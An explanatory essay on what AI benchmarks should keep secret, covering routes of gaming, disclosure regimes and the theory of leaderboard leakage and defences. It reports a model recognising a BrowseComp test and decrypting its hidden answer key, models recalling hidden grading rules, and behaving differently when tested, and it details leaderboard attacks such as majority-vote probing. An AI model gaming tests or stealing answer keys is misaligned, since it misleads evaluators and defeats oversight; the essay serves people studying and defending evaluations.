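# Partial disclosure in AI evaluations and what secrecy protects

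## What an evaluation can keep secret, from whom, and against what

An AI evaluation is a test of what an AI system can do or how it behaves. Evaluators give a model a set of tasks, score its responses and report the result. A benchmark is an evaluation given to many models. Developers quote benchmark scores when they release a model, customers use them to choose between products, and companies and governments use evaluations to judge whether a model is too dangerous to release. Developers therefore have good reason to want high scores, and there are ways to get them without building a better model.

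Many classic benchmarks are entirely public. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues credit that openness with fast progress, because it gave researchers a shared goal. But large language models learn from text gathered across the internet, which includes published tests. In 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older problems from the programming-contest site Codeforces and none out of ten recent ones, which suggested that it had memorised the older ones. Many evaluators now publish some parts of a test and hide others. A test's *disclosure regime* is the rule for which parts people see, who sees them and when.

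### The parts of an evaluation

Suppose an institute wants to know how well language models fix bugs in computer programs. Its staff write 200 *items*. Each item contains a short program with one error, and the model must give the number of the faulty line and a repaired version of the program. The *answer key* lists the 200 correct line numbers. The *grader* is a script that compares the model's line number with the key and then runs the repaired program through a set of software tests. Under the *scoring rule*, an item counts as solved only if both the line number and the repair are correct, and the score is the percentage of items solved. The *item-level results* record which items each model solved and what it wrote.

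The institute also has a *design*, which describes the skill the test is meant to measure and gives evidence that the test measures it. The evidence might be that programmers who do well on the 200 items also do well at fixing real software. The fact that a test is taking place can also be secret.

Truong and colleagues want evaluators to publish an evaluation's design but hide its *content*, meaning the items, the key, the grader's decision rule and the scoring rule. This withholds what a developer would need to cheat and still gives readers what they need to interpret a score. But content and design overlap, since a design document detailed enough to be useful also shows a developer what to practise.

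The institute must consider five parties: the model during training, the model during the test, the model's developer, rival developers, and the public. Institutes usually hide part of an evaluation from models in training by hiding it from the public, since anything on the open web can end up in the next training set. During the test, the model has to read the items, but the institute can keep the answer key and the software tests out of its reach and switch off web search. It can also try to hide the fact that it is a test by making the items look like ordinary requests. A developer may see more than the public because its servers process the items. If it also sees more than its rivals, the ranking is unfair even if nobody cheats on purpose.

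Keeping something secret from one of these parties does not guarantee that it is secret from another. Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of tasks that a model carries out on a computer's command line, leaves its grading tests out of the instructions given to the model. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro still stated grading rules from those hidden tests on 9 of 63 tasks, while its predecessor did so on 1. One task asked for a harmonisation in the style of Bach without giving vocal ranges, yet the model listed all four ranges that the hidden test checks. Single matches like this are weak evidence, because an automatic judge counted them and the model could have learned the ranges from a harmony textbook. The experiments replicate an earlier study by Schaeffer and Räuker, which had stronger evidence. When they edited a task to contradict a hidden rule,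 Kimi K3.1 kept following the rule. The model had probably been exposed to the tests in training, even though it could not see them while it worked.

### Six routes of gaming

Gaming means raising a score without a matching rise in the ability or behaviour the test is meant to measure. The simplest way is *memorising items*. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, a recent model from the Chinese company Baidu, answers a problem from the public programming benchmark HumanEval and then writes out the next problems in the set word for word, including a misspelling in the original. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that the model reproduced 96 percent of HumanEval's problems together with their reference solutions. When the researchers marked every recited item as wrong, the model's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, taking it from first to last among four models. This rule is harsh, because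 the model might have solved some of those items unaided, but the other three models lost between 1.3 and 5 points under it.

*Learning from returned scores* is possible even when the answer key is secret. Suppose the institute publishes its items, hides the key and lets developers upload answers as often as they like. A developer changes one line number, uploads the file again and sees the score rise from 61.0 to 61.5 percent. Each of the 200 items is worth half a percentage point, so the new line number is correct. Developers can also do this without intending to cheat, by trying many versions of a model and keeping the changes that raise the score.

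A developer can *train to the task* knowing only what kind of test is coming, without seeing the items or any scores. The developer in the example could generate a million faulty programs and train a model to fix them, tune the model to the expected answer format, or guess what the grader rewards. This isn't gaming if the model also gets better at fixing real software, because the higher score then reflects a real improvement.

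*Exploiting the grader* means producing responses that score well without being good. The institute's script runs each repaired program on a limited number of inputs, and a model could write a program that returns the expected outputs for those inputs and fails on all others. MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs the safety benchmark AILuminate, is concerned about another form of exploitation. AILuminate sends chatbots prompts that invite harmful answers, and a group of language models grades the responses. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) withholds the exact models, the data used to fine-tune them and the logic that combines their grades. A developer with a copy of the grader could use it to check every draft answer and block those it would mark as unsafe, so a system that is not fully safe would get a perfect score.

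Hiding test items does not stop a developer from *reporting only the best of many attempts*, which exploits luck. If 27 versions of a model each had a 60 percent chance of solving any of the institute's items, their scores would scatter around 60 percent with a standard deviation of about 3.5 points, and the best score would average about 67 percent. Meta reportedly tested 27 versions of its Llama 4 model on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote on anonymous pairs of answers, and published only the strongest.

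The last route is *behaving differently when tested*. A model may recognise a safety test and behave well only while it lasts. Models can recognise tests. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was working on a question from BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find on the web, when it began to suspect that the question came from a benchmark. It went through a list of known benchmarks until it found the right one. The Decoder reported that it then located the encrypted answers and their key, and decrypted all 1,266. In this run, recognising the test led the model to another of the routes, stealing the answer key.

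### Disclosure regimes in use

*Charting the European LLM Benchmarking Landscape* (Vintar, Kuzman Pungeršek and colleagues, 2025) sorts benchmark datasets by who can access them: public, public without answers, private but open to researchers, and private and closed. A catch-all class includes tests whose items change continually. The table below also covers access to the grader, the results and the audits that outsiders carry out under confidentiality.

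| Regime | Example | Shown | Hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything public | HELM, Stanford University's collection of benchmarks | Items, responses, scoring scripts, design | Almost nothing; some medical items, for patients' privacy |
| Items public, answers hidden | Prediction contests on the competition site Kaggle | Test inputs; a provisional ranking while entries are open | Answers; the final ranking until the close |
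| Public sample, hidden set | MLCommons' AILuminate | 1,200 practice prompts, hazard definitions, scoring rule | 12,000 official prompts; the make-up of the grader |
| Encrypted publication | BrowseComp | Encrypted answers, with the key in public code | Readable answers, from anyone who does not decrypt them |
| Sequestered data, published protocol | Face recognition tests of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | Procedures, software interface, error rates | Test images, often even after the test |
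| Undisclosed set run by a company | SEAL, the leaderboards of the data company Scale AI | Rankings, broad task categories, a description of the method | Items and scoring thresholds |
| Confidential access for auditors | A 2026 pilot on Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Overall scores, to the evaluators | Items, from Google; model weights, from the evaluators |

Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM) comes closest to full openness, with a web page where anyone can inspect individual prompts and responses. Under HELM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*, volunteers have kept the code and leaderboards online since June 1, 2026, but they add no new evaluations.

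AILuminate discloses some parts of its content more widely than others. Three main suppliers wrote the prompts, and MLCommons drew two sets of 12,000 at random from the same pool. Developers use the practice set to find faults in their systems, which are then graded on the official set. MLCommons publishes a tenth of the practice set, gives out the rest on request and keeps the official set confidential. It also holds reserve prompts, which it can rotate into the official set to check whether a system does worse on new material. The scoring rule is public. The score is the percentage of responses that break the rules, and the top grade requires 0.1 percent or less. Developers can therefore train their systems as much as they like on prompts similar to those in the official set. That may not matter much for a safety test, provided that the improvement carries over to real users.

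NIST keeps its test data and has developers send in their software, the reverse of the usual arrangement. For a recent video test, described in *FRTE Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) 2024*, developers wrap their programs behind a published interface, encrypt the package and supply a download link. NIST then runs the software on its own computers. Under the rules in *Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019), the software may not contact any server; if NIST catches a program trying, it stops all of that organisation's tests and deletes its reports. Developers learn which kinds of photograph to expect, such as mugshots or visa pictures, but never see the test images. In *How NIST helps facial recognition make better matches* (Route Fifty, 2018), Grother calls such sequestered databases the "gold standard" because they leave fewer opportunities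 to cheat.

Scale AI cannot claim a government agency's neutrality, because it sells training data to developers whose models it also ranks. Its secrecy keeps outsiders from checking a firm with an interest in the result. Auditors with confidential access, by contrast, may see things that the public never will. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) note in *Double Blind Evals* that some evaluators receive a model's weights for high-stakes work such as probing its internal activations, and that these evaluators tend to have close ties to the developer.

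### Why an AI test is harder to keep secret than the SAT

The SAT, an American college admission test, keeps its questions secret but makes its design public. College Board's *Assessment Framework for the Digital SAT Suite* (2022) describes the test's length, the distribution of questions across subjects and the supporting research, and it includes sample questions. Each student receives a unique but comparable version of the test. College Board's *SAT Testing Rules* (2026) bind every test taker by contract.

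Truong and colleagues argue that leaks from human tests stay fairly contained because people remember little of what they read in an exam, but the SAT's history casts doubt on this. In 2016 Reuters obtained hundreds of questions from future exams, and College Board's lawyer warned that publishing any of them would destroy their value (THE Journal, *Massive Breach Exposes Hundreds of Questions for Future SAT Exams*, 2016). In 2018 College Board reportedly gave American students an exam it had already used in Asia, after the questions and answers had circulated online for weeks (Gewertz, *Was the SAT Leaked?*, 2018). The SAT is now digital, but apparent copies of recent questions are again on social media and other websites (New York Times, *Students Are Finding New Ways to Cheat on the SAT*, 2026).

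The two cases differ in how a leak happens. Someone has to break a rule to get SAT questions out of the exam room. When a model runs on its developer's servers, the evaluator sends the developer each item as plain text in the normal course of the test, and the developer can log it. A student leaves with whatever they remember of one version, whereas a full run of AILuminate's official set could give the developer an exact copy of 12,000 prompts.

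The log does not contain the answer key, or the grader if the evaluator runs it elsewhere, but a developer with the items can pay experts to answer them. Many developers promise not to keep test prompts, but as Trask and colleagues point out, evaluators have to trust these promises, and items could still end up in later training data by accident. Models with downloadable weights avoid the problem because evaluators can run them on their own machines, much as NIST does. Developers of the leading proprietary models guard their weights too closely to allow this. Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator who has received an unprotected copy of such weights to keep a benchmark secret. Their pilot, the last entry in the table, put the model and prompts together in a secure enclave, a hardware-protected computing environment whose operator cannot read its contents.

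### Hiding, withholding feedback and single use

"Private benchmark" can refer to three separate precautions. An evaluator can hide part of the benchmark, such as the test items or the grader. It can limit feedback by returning scores rarely, coarsely or only after a contest has closed. Or it can use each set of items once and then replace it.

If the institute keeps its 200 items secret but returns a score every day, developers can tune their models to those items without reading one. If it puts the items on the web but withholds scores until a closing date, it prevents this tuning, but models can still memorise the items. If it writes 200 new items for every round, old logs and scores lose most of their value, and it can safely publish the previous round for others to inspect. New items don't stop developers from training models for the task, since the next round will resemble the last,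 and they don't fix a grader with a known weakness.

The 2018 SAT failure came from reusing an exam that the College Board had kept secret before its first use. NIST hides its images and also limits feedback. It accepts one submission from each developer every four months, partly to save computing time and partly to slow down tuning to the test data, and it kept that limit when it renamed the programme. Using each test only once would protect more, but writing new items is expensive, and scores from different rounds are comparable only if the rounds are equally hard.

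## Theory: how a hidden test set leaks through its scores

Every score an evaluator returns reveals a little about the hidden test set, which is one reason NIST limits submissions. Computer scientists have worked out how much a score can reveal, and the amount depends mainly on whether developers chose their models before or after they saw earlier scores.

### Models chosen in advance

Suppose an evaluator draws n items at random from a very large pool, keeps them secret and scores k models on them. A model's *true score* is what it would get on the whole pool. Its score on the n items will be higher or lower by luck, and the largest of these errors is likely to be bigger when the evaluator tests more models.

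Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, give the standard bound on this error. By a result known as Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that any one model's score is off by more than ε is at most 2·exp(−2ε²n). The chance that at least one of the k models is off by that much is at most k times as large. If we call that chance δ and solve for ε, we find that with probability at least 1 − δ, every one of the k scores is within

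√( ln(2k/δ) / (2n) )

of the model's true score. For 1,000 items and δ = 0.05, this margin is 4.3 percentage points for a single model, 6.4 points for 100 models and 8.0 points for 10,000. Going from 100 models to 10,000 adds only 1.6 points, because k sits inside a logarithm. If this were the whole story, evaluators could reuse a hidden test set thousands of times.

The bound holds only if nobody used the hidden items, or scores on them, to choose the models. In practice, developers submit a model, look at the score, change the model and submit again. Researchers call such a series of submissions *adaptive*.

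### A high score from random guesses

Suppose an entrant who knows nothing about the subject takes a test of 1,000 yes/no items. The entrant submits 100 separate sets of random answers and gets a score for each. A random entry gets about 500 answers right, give or take 16. If an entry scores below half, the entrant reverses all its answers, so 491 right answers become 509. After these reversals, the average entry is right on 51.3 percent of the items.

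The entrant now combines the 100 entries by majority vote. On each item there are 100 votes, each with a 51.3 percent chance of being right. On average 51.3 votes are right, with a standard deviation of 5, so the majority is right on about 60 percent of the items. For k random entries and n items, the expected score is about

Φ( √( 2k / (πn) ) ),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The table compares this score with the margin for models chosen in advance.

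| Random entries | Majority vote's score on the 1,000 hidden items | Its accuracy on new items | Margin for the same number of models chosen in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60% | 50% | 6.4 points |
| 400 | 69% | 50% | 7.0 points |
| 1,000 | 79% | 50% | 7.3 points |

The entrant has never seen an item or an answer and has learned nothing about the subject. The random entries stay within the margin, as the bound predicts. The majority vote exceeds the margin because the entrant used the earlier scores to build it.

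Simulations agree with the formula. In *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard*, Zheng (2015) ran the attack against 1,000 hidden answers, and the score climbed from 50 to about 80 percent within 1,000 submissions. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) includes a program for the attack of less than twenty lines. Blum and Hardt tried a slightly weaker version, which discards the low-scoring entries instead of reversing them. Of their 12,000 hidden answers, 4,000 counted towards the public ranking. The attack raised the score on those 4,000, but the final entry did no better than chance on the other 8,000. The attacker did not need to know which answers counted.

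Anyone who gets exact scores can do better than the majority vote by changing one answer at a time, as in the earlier bug-fixing test. That method reveals all 1,000 answers after 1,001 submissions. The majority vote is more worrying in practice because it works with approximate scores and resembles what honest developers do when they combine models that scored well.

### Why ordinary entrants may leak less

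These results prove that scores can leak this much, but they don't describe how developers behave. Real competitions have mostly shown far less overfitting (scores rising on the test set without rising on new data). One reason may be that many tests have more than two possible answers per item.

Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019) proved in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* that the number of submissions an attacker needs for a given gain grows at least in proportion to the number of equally likely answers. They also attacked ImageNet, a benchmark in which models sort 50,000 test images into 1,000 categories. Their attacker started with a model that was right about 75 percent of the time and used its predictions to narrow down the possible categories for each image. The best attack gained about 3 points after 5,000 submissions. By the formula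 above, 5,000 random entries on 50,000 yes/no items would gain 10 points. The ImageNet attack also takes more skill, so Feldman and colleagues suspect that a well-meaning researcher is less likely to carry it out by accident.

This should apply even more strongly to language-model benchmarks with free-form answers, where one score reveals very little about any particular answer. A developer can still use the score to choose which of two versions of a model to keep.

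### Fewer and coarser scores

The simplest defence is to cap the number of submissions. With 1,000 yes/no items, a cap of 25 limits the expected gain from the majority vote to about 5 points. The gain depends on the ratio of submissions to items, so a test with 10,000 items could allow 250 submissions for the same expected gain. But a cap also stops honest entrants from improving their models, and entrants can get around it by opening more accounts.

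Rounding the scores offers little protection. The majority vote still works when the reported scores are off by as much as 1/√n, which is 3.2 percentage points for 1,000 items. Kaggle rounded scores to five decimal places when Blum and Hardt wrote, which would be too fine to stop the majority vote on any test with fewer than ten billion items. An evaluator who rounded coarsely enough to stop it could no longer tell similar models apart.

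Showing only exact ranks instead of scores doesn't stop the leak either. Zheng describes an entrant with two accounts who submits the same answers from both, except for one item. The account that ranks higher has that item right. By alternating between the accounts and changing one answer at a time, the entrant can reach a perfect score.

Some scoring rules reveal several answers at once. Kaggle often uses log loss, which depends on the probability an entry gave to each correct answer. An entrant can choose a different probability for each of several items so that every possible combination of correct answers produces a different total. One sufficiently precise score then reveals all of those answers. *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard* (2017), which studies such attacks, recommends judging contestants only on items that never contributed to a reported score. This protects the final ranking,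 but the public ranking is still unreliable during the contest.

Using new test items for each submission would remove the leak, but 100 submissions would then require 100 test sets. Much of the theory is about getting similar protection from a single set.

### The reusable holdout

*Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) shows how to limit this leakage using differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics about a group without exposing anyone's record. A method is differentially private if changing one record hardly changes the probability of any output. For a test, the records are the items and the outputs are the reported scores. Because the scores hardly depend on any single item, an entrant who sees only the scores cannot fit a model closely to the particular items in the set. The evaluator can get this protection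 by adding random noise to each score. The number of items needed to keep the scores reliable then grows roughly with the square root of the number of submissions, rather than in direct proportion to it, as it does with exact scores.

The same researchers turned this idea into a practical procedure called Thresholdout in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015). The developer has a training set and can use it freely. The evaluator keeps a hidden set, or *holdout*, drawn from the same population. For each model the developer submits, the evaluator does the following:

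1. Score the model on both sets and compare the results.
2. If they differ by less than a threshold, such as 4 points plus or minus some random noise, report the training score. The developer could already compute that score, and learns only that the hidden one is close to it.
3. If they differ by more, report the hidden score with noise added, and deduct one from a fixed budget.
4. Stop answering when the budget runs out.

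Checking a model uses up some of the budget only if the model has overfitted to the training set, so that it does noticeably worse on the hidden set. Until the budget runs out, every reported score is, with high probability, within a chosen tolerance of the true score. The number of hidden items needed to guarantee this grows with the logarithm of the number of submissions and roughly with the square root of the budget. A developer can therefore check an enormous number of models if few of them overfit.

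Dwork and colleagues tested Thresholdout on random data. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 hidden ones, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random yes/no label, so no model could do better than 50 percent. A simulated analyst built a model from 500 attributes that seemed to predict the label in both sets. The model scored over 63 percent on an ordinary holdout because the analyst had already used the hidden set to choose the attributes. Thresholdout prevented this inflated score. In a second experiment, 20 of the attributes were weakly predictive, and the analyst still found a good model with Thresholdout. The experiments used less noise and a lower threshold than the proof requires, so the formal guarantee doesn't cover them.

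The procedure suits benchmarks that have a practice set drawn from the same pool as the official one, as AILuminate does. It would work less well if developers trained on the practice prompts, because their models would then score higher on the practice set than on the official one, and every check could use up some of the budget.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's method, the Ladder, needs no training set. It aims to report an accurate score only for each entrant's best entry so far, which is all a leaderboard has to show. The evaluator picks a margin, say one point, and scores each new entry privately. If the new score beats the entrant's displayed score by more than the margin, the evaluator displays the new score, rounded to the nearest point. Otherwise the displayed score stays the same.

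Suppose an entrant's displayed score is 70. An entry that scores 70.6 leaves it at 70, so the entrant cannot tell whether the entry scored 70.6 or 40. An entry that scores 71.4 raises the displayed score to 71.

The proof that this works goes back to the bound for models chosen in advance. With a one-point margin, the displayed score can rise only about 100 times, however many entries arrive. Everything an entrant learns is therefore a short list of which entries raised the score and what the new score was. There are only so many possible lists, and each leads a given entrant to one particular next model. Blum and Hardt count all the models an entrant could ever reach and apply the earlier bound to the whole collection. With a well-chosen margin, the displayed score differs from the true score of the entrant's best model by at most a constant times

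( ln(kn) / n )^(1/3).

For Kaggle's mechanism, which reports a score for every entry, the error can grow like √(k/n). A hundred times as many submissions can make that error ten times as large, while the Ladder's bound barely increases. When Blum and Hardt ran the majority vote against both systems with 4,000 hidden answers, Kaggle's scores soon drifted far from the truth, while the Ladder's stayed close. Under the Ladder, each random entry that sets a new record makes the next one harder to reach, so the attacker soon stops getting information.

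But the formal guarantee is weak for tests of ordinary size. With 1,000 items and 1,000 submissions, Blum and Hardt's theorem allows an error of about 36 percentage points at 95 percent confidence, even with the best choice of margin. With 50,000 items, it still allows about 9.5 points. The bound shrinks with the cube root of the number of items, so making it ten times tighter takes about a thousand times as many items. The Ladder did much better than this bound in the simulation, but the simulation tested only one attack.

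Blum and Hardt also replayed 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle contest on predicting the quality of photographs, using a version of the Ladder that sets its own margin with a statistical test. The rankings barely changed. The contest had little overfitting, so the replay shows that the Ladder does little harm to a ranking that is already sound, but it could not show a benefit. Blum and Hardt suggest that honest analysts may often guard against overfitting in the same way, by checking only whether a new model clearly beats their previous best.

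### Attacks on the Ladder

The Ladder keeps a separate record for each account, which gives entrants a reason to open several. An entrant who opens a new account for every submission gets a score every time, and the Ladder then protects the test set no better than an ordinary leaderboard. In Zheng's version of the guarantee, the error therefore grows with the cube root of the number of accounts, but only slowly with the number of submissions.

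Zheng also broke the version that sets its own margin. That version requires a smaller improvement when two entries are very similar, because even a small difference between them is statistically meaningful. Zheng's attacker starts with an entry that answers yes to half the items and no to the other half, and swaps one yes with one no in each submission. If both answers were wrong before the swap, the score rises by two items, which is just enough to clear the small margin, so the displayed score changes and the attacker learns both correct answers.

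Chaibub Neto, Hoff and colleagues (2016), in *Reducing Overfitting in Challenge-Based Competitions*, found an attack that works on small tests, such as those in the biomedical contests they organise, which may have data on only a few hundred patients. The attacker wants to predict a number, such as a patient's score on a memory test, from hundreds of measurements. In the first round, the attacker submits one simple model for each measurement and keeps the measurement that last improved the displayed score, since it must fit the hidden answers fairly well, if only by chance. In the second round, the attacker combines this measurement with each of the others in turn and again keeps the last one that improves the score. Each round adds one more measurement to the model.

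They simulated this with 120 patients, about 40 of them in the leaderboard set, and 1,000 measurements unrelated to the answers. After ten rounds and almost 10,000 submissions, the displayed error had fallen to about 0.4. The expected true error was still about 1, the same as predicting the average for everyone. The Ladder can therefore fail badly on small tests when submissions are unlimited. This is consistent with Blum and Hardt's theorem, which covers only scores with a fixed range and gives almost no guarantee for 40 patients.

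They propose blurring the displayed score. The evaluator repeatedly draws random samples from the leaderboard patients, with repeats allowed, scores the model on each sample and reports the average. Averaging ten samples left enough noise to hide which measurement had caused an improvement, but averaging 1,000 left too little. An attacker can still submit the same model many times and average out the noise, so the evaluator also has to reject duplicates or limit submissions. Chaibub Neto and colleagues think an organiser who now allows 3 submissions might safely allow 30 or 300 with the Ladder or their noisy version of it. They add that most participants would never attack a leaderboard this aggressively.

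Hardt later showed how an attacker can make the original Ladder keep releasing scores on larger tests. The attacker needs some easy items whose answers are already known. They deliberately answer these wrong at first and correct a few more with each submission, so every entry beats the last and receives a score. Subtracting the known gain leaves the score on the hard items, which the attacker can use in a majority vote. Hardt's defence is again to add noise. In simulations, noise with a standard deviation of 3/√n, where n is the number of test items, mostly stopped the attack. That is 3 percentage points on a test with 10,000 items but 9.5 on one with 1,000, which would hide most of the differences a leaderboard is meant to measure.

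## Theory: how developers respond when they do not know how they will be tested

An evaluator can hide a fixed set of test items, but scores can leak the answers. An evaluator can also hide which kinds of task count, or how much each one counts, which affects what developers work on. A developer who knows that a test covers only programming and mathematics can train for those and neglect the rest. The score will then reflect real skill, but the model may be poor at other things people need. A developer who doesn't know what the test covers may prepare more broadly.

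Economists call deliberate vagueness about what earns a reward *strategic opacity*. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) traces the idea to the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who argued in 1830 that candidates for the civil service would study every subject if they could not tell what the examiners would pick.

### Hidden weights

Ederer and colleagues model an employer who wants a worker to do two tasks about equally well. The worker finds one task easier, and only the worker knows which. The employer pays a fixed rate for each unit of measured performance. The same reasoning could apply to an evaluator who tests developers on programming and medicine.

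If the employer publishes equal rates, the worker does only the easier task. Paying more for the harder task would fix this, but the employer doesn't know which task is harder for the worker. Letting the worker choose between two pay schemes doesn't help either. The scheme meant to get a programmer to practise medicine pays more for medicine, so it appeals most to someone who already finds medicine easy. Ederer and colleagues prove that no menu of this kind gets both types of worker to do both tasks.

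Suppose the employer instead announces that a coin flip will decide which task earns money. A worker who has done only one task now faces a gamble, while one who has done both equally gets the same pay either way. A risk-averse worker, who would give up some average pay for more certainty, therefore spreads effort as a form of insurance. If the worker does some of both tasks, the gap between effort on the easier task and effort on the harder one is

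ln(λ) / (rβ),

where λ is the cost of effort on the harder task relative to the easier one, r is the worker's risk aversion and β is the rate of pay. Suppose the harder task costs 20 percent more effort and β is 1. With r = 4, the worker puts 55 percent of the effort into the easier task. The share rises to 71 percent with r = 1 and 91 percent with r = 0.5. Below about r = 0.4, the worker ignores the harder task completely.

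The result holds only if the worker is risk-averse, because a worker who cares only about average pay treats the coin flip as two equal rates. The worker must also know which task is harder and the employer must not, because an employer who knew could publish a higher rate for that task. Finally, the employer must value balance enough to justify the extra burden on the worker. If any of these conditions fails, some published scheme does better, because the employer has to compensate the worker for the risk the coin flip adds. Secrecy works best when the two tasks are almost equally hard, when the worker is very risk-averse, or when luck has little effect on measured performance or affects both tasks alike.

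With many tasks, the employer can reward a random few. Rewarding fewer of them gives the worker a stronger reason to balance effort, but makes pay depend more on luck.

It is unclear how well this carries over to AI. Evaluators don't usually pay developers, so a developer who dislikes the risk may decline to take part. The case for secrecy also depends on keeping the pay scheme simple. Ederer and colleagues note that a more complicated published scheme could create the same incentives at lower cost. For example, an evaluator might publish a rule that gives most weight to a model's weakest subject.

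The employer can also choose the rates after seeing the work. This encourages even more balance, because the more a worker concentrates on one task, the less likely the employer is to reward that task. In their paper on private benchmarks, Truong and colleagues likewise distinguish a hidden rule from one that the evaluator has not yet decided. A developer can try to guess a secret pass mark only if the evaluator has already set it. However, an evaluator who sets the pass mark after seeing the scores could choose one that favours a particular company.

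### Random rules and the price of opacity

*Strategic classification* is the study of decision rules that people try to game, such as a bank's rule for approving loans. Applicants can change what the bank sees, such as by opening more credit cards, without becoming more likely to repay. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) shows that a partly random rule can make decisions more accurate and reduce the effort people waste on gaming.

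Suppose passing a safety test is worth 10 units of money to a developer, and each point gained by gaming costs 1 unit. If the pass mark is 80, a developer whose model deserves 75 will pay 5 units to pass. Now suppose the chance of passing rises steadily from zero at 70 points to certainty at 90. Each extra point adds 5 percentage points to the chance of passing, which is worth half a unit, so gaming costs more than it gains. But luck then decides some results, and a model that deserves 75 passes a quarter of the time. Truong and colleagues point out that a hidden test set that keeps changing has a similar effect, because the same model can get a different score each time.

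Hiding a fixed rule is different and can backfire. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) studies a bank that has already adjusted its rule to account for gaming. The paper defines the *price of opacity* as the bank's error rate when applicants must guess the rule, minus its error rate when the rule is public.

Suppose the bank wants to accept everyone who deserves a score of 80 or more, and knows that applicants can add up to 10 points by gaming, so it sets the bar at 90. If the bar is public, everyone who deserves a loan reaches 90, by gaming if necessary, and everyone else falls short. If the bar is secret and applicants believe it is 88, those who deserve between 80 and 88 game only up to 88, and those between 88 and 90 don't game at all. The bank then rejects everyone who deserves between 80 and 90 because applicants guessed the bar two points too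 low.

Ghalme and colleagues prove that secrecy raises the error rate whenever the share of applicants whose outcome it changes is more than twice the public rule's error rate. The bank would have accepted all of these applicants under the public rule but rejects them under secrecy. In an experiment with 20,222 loan records from the lending site Prosper, secrecy raised the error rate by about 9 percentage points when applicants had seen few past decisions, and still by about 4 points when each had seen 4,096.

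Applicants with few contacts on the site had less information to guess from. By analogy, secrecy could favour large AI developers that have taken many tests or can compare results with others. A hidden grader could also fail a capable model because its developer guessed the wrong answer format. But the result isn't a general case against secrecy, because Ghalme and colleagues also found examples in which secrecy reduced errors. The bank can avoid the problem if it knows what applicants will guess, and an evaluator who hasn't raised the pass mark to allow for gaming also avoids the problem in the example.

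### The evaluation game

*Strategic Evaluation*, a paper by Truong, Wang and colleagues for the 2026 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, applies these ideas to AI benchmarks. Their model has one evaluator and one developer. F is the set of all tasks that matter to society, and |F| is the number of tasks. A task can be a single prompt or a whole benchmark. Each task f has a weight μ(f), which reflects how often people need it, and the weights add up to 1. The evaluator wants the developer to build the AI model with the best weighted average performance over all of F.

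Neither side knows all the tasks. The developer may know some that the evaluator does not, such as problems found in its own safety tests, and some tasks are unknown to both. The game has three steps:

1. The evaluator announces how it will choose tasks and turn performance into a score.
2. The developer builds a model.
3. The evaluator chooses the tasks and publishes the score, which is all the developer cares about.

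In this game, training for a task makes the model better at it, so the game does not involve memorising answers. The danger is that the developer trains too narrowly.

If the evaluator publishes a fixed set of tasks, the developer builds whichever model does best on them. Tasks outside the set don't affect the score, so the developer has no reason to improve on them. Truong and colleagues prove a worst-case result: for any such set, there is some possible world in which society loses out. In practice, a model trained on programming may also get better at other kinds of reasoning, and customers may demand skills that the benchmark omits.

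Now suppose the evaluator keeps its pool of tasks secret and scores the model on one task drawn at random. The developer has to guess what is in the pool. If π̃(f) is the weight the developer expects task f to have in the pool, its best strategy is to maximise average performance under π̃. A task the evaluator has never heard of can then influence training if the developer thinks it might be in the pool.

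The table gives a small example. Society needs programming, mathematics, medicine and law equally, but the evaluator knows only about programming and mathematics. The model can score from 0 to 100 in each subject, but the squares of its four scores can add up to at most 10,000, so the developer has to trade one subject off against another.

| What the developer knows or expects | Programming | Mathematics | Medicine | Law | Average |
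|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published test of programming and mathematics | 71 | 71 | 0 | 0 | 35 |
| Hidden test, expected weights 25/25/25/25 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Hidden test, expected weights 35/35/15/15 | 65 | 65 | 28 | 28 | 46 |
| Hidden test, expected weights 80/10/5/5 | 99 | 12 | 6 | 6 | 31 |

A good guess brings most of the possible benefit, while a bad guess makes secrecy worse than publication.

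Truong and colleagues prove that the loss to society from a hidden, randomly drawn task is at most

4B · TV(µ, π̃).

B is the largest possible difference between any two models on a single task. TV is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the true weights and those the developer expects. TV is 0 if the developer guesses perfectly and 1 if the two sets of weights have no task in common.

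Under the developer's expected weights, the model it builds is at least as good as the one society would prefer. Society can therefore lose only where the true weights differ from the expected ones, and each task adds at most B times the difference in its weight. These differences sum to twice the total variation distance, so the loss is at most 2B · TV, half the published bound. Even this tighter bound is very loose. In the third row of the table, where TV is 0.2 and B is 100 points, the published bound is 80 points and the tighter one is 40, while the actual loss is about 4.

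The worker who faces the coin flip must be risk-averse for secrecy to change their behaviour, but this developer need not be. The worker already knows that both tasks count equally on average, so secrecy only adds risk. In the evaluation game, secrecy changes which tasks the developer expects to count. The random draw alone would not do this, because a developer who knew the whole pool would maximise its average performance on that pool, as if the evaluator had published and scored every task in it.

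### Noise and leakage

A score based on a single task is very noisy. If the evaluator averages the results of k tasks drawn from a much larger pool, the variance of the score is about σ²/k, where σ² is the variance of the model's performance across tasks. But the developer also learns something about the pool from each task drawn. In the repeated version of the game, the evaluator reveals the k tasks after each round, so the developer has seen m = kt tasks after t rounds.

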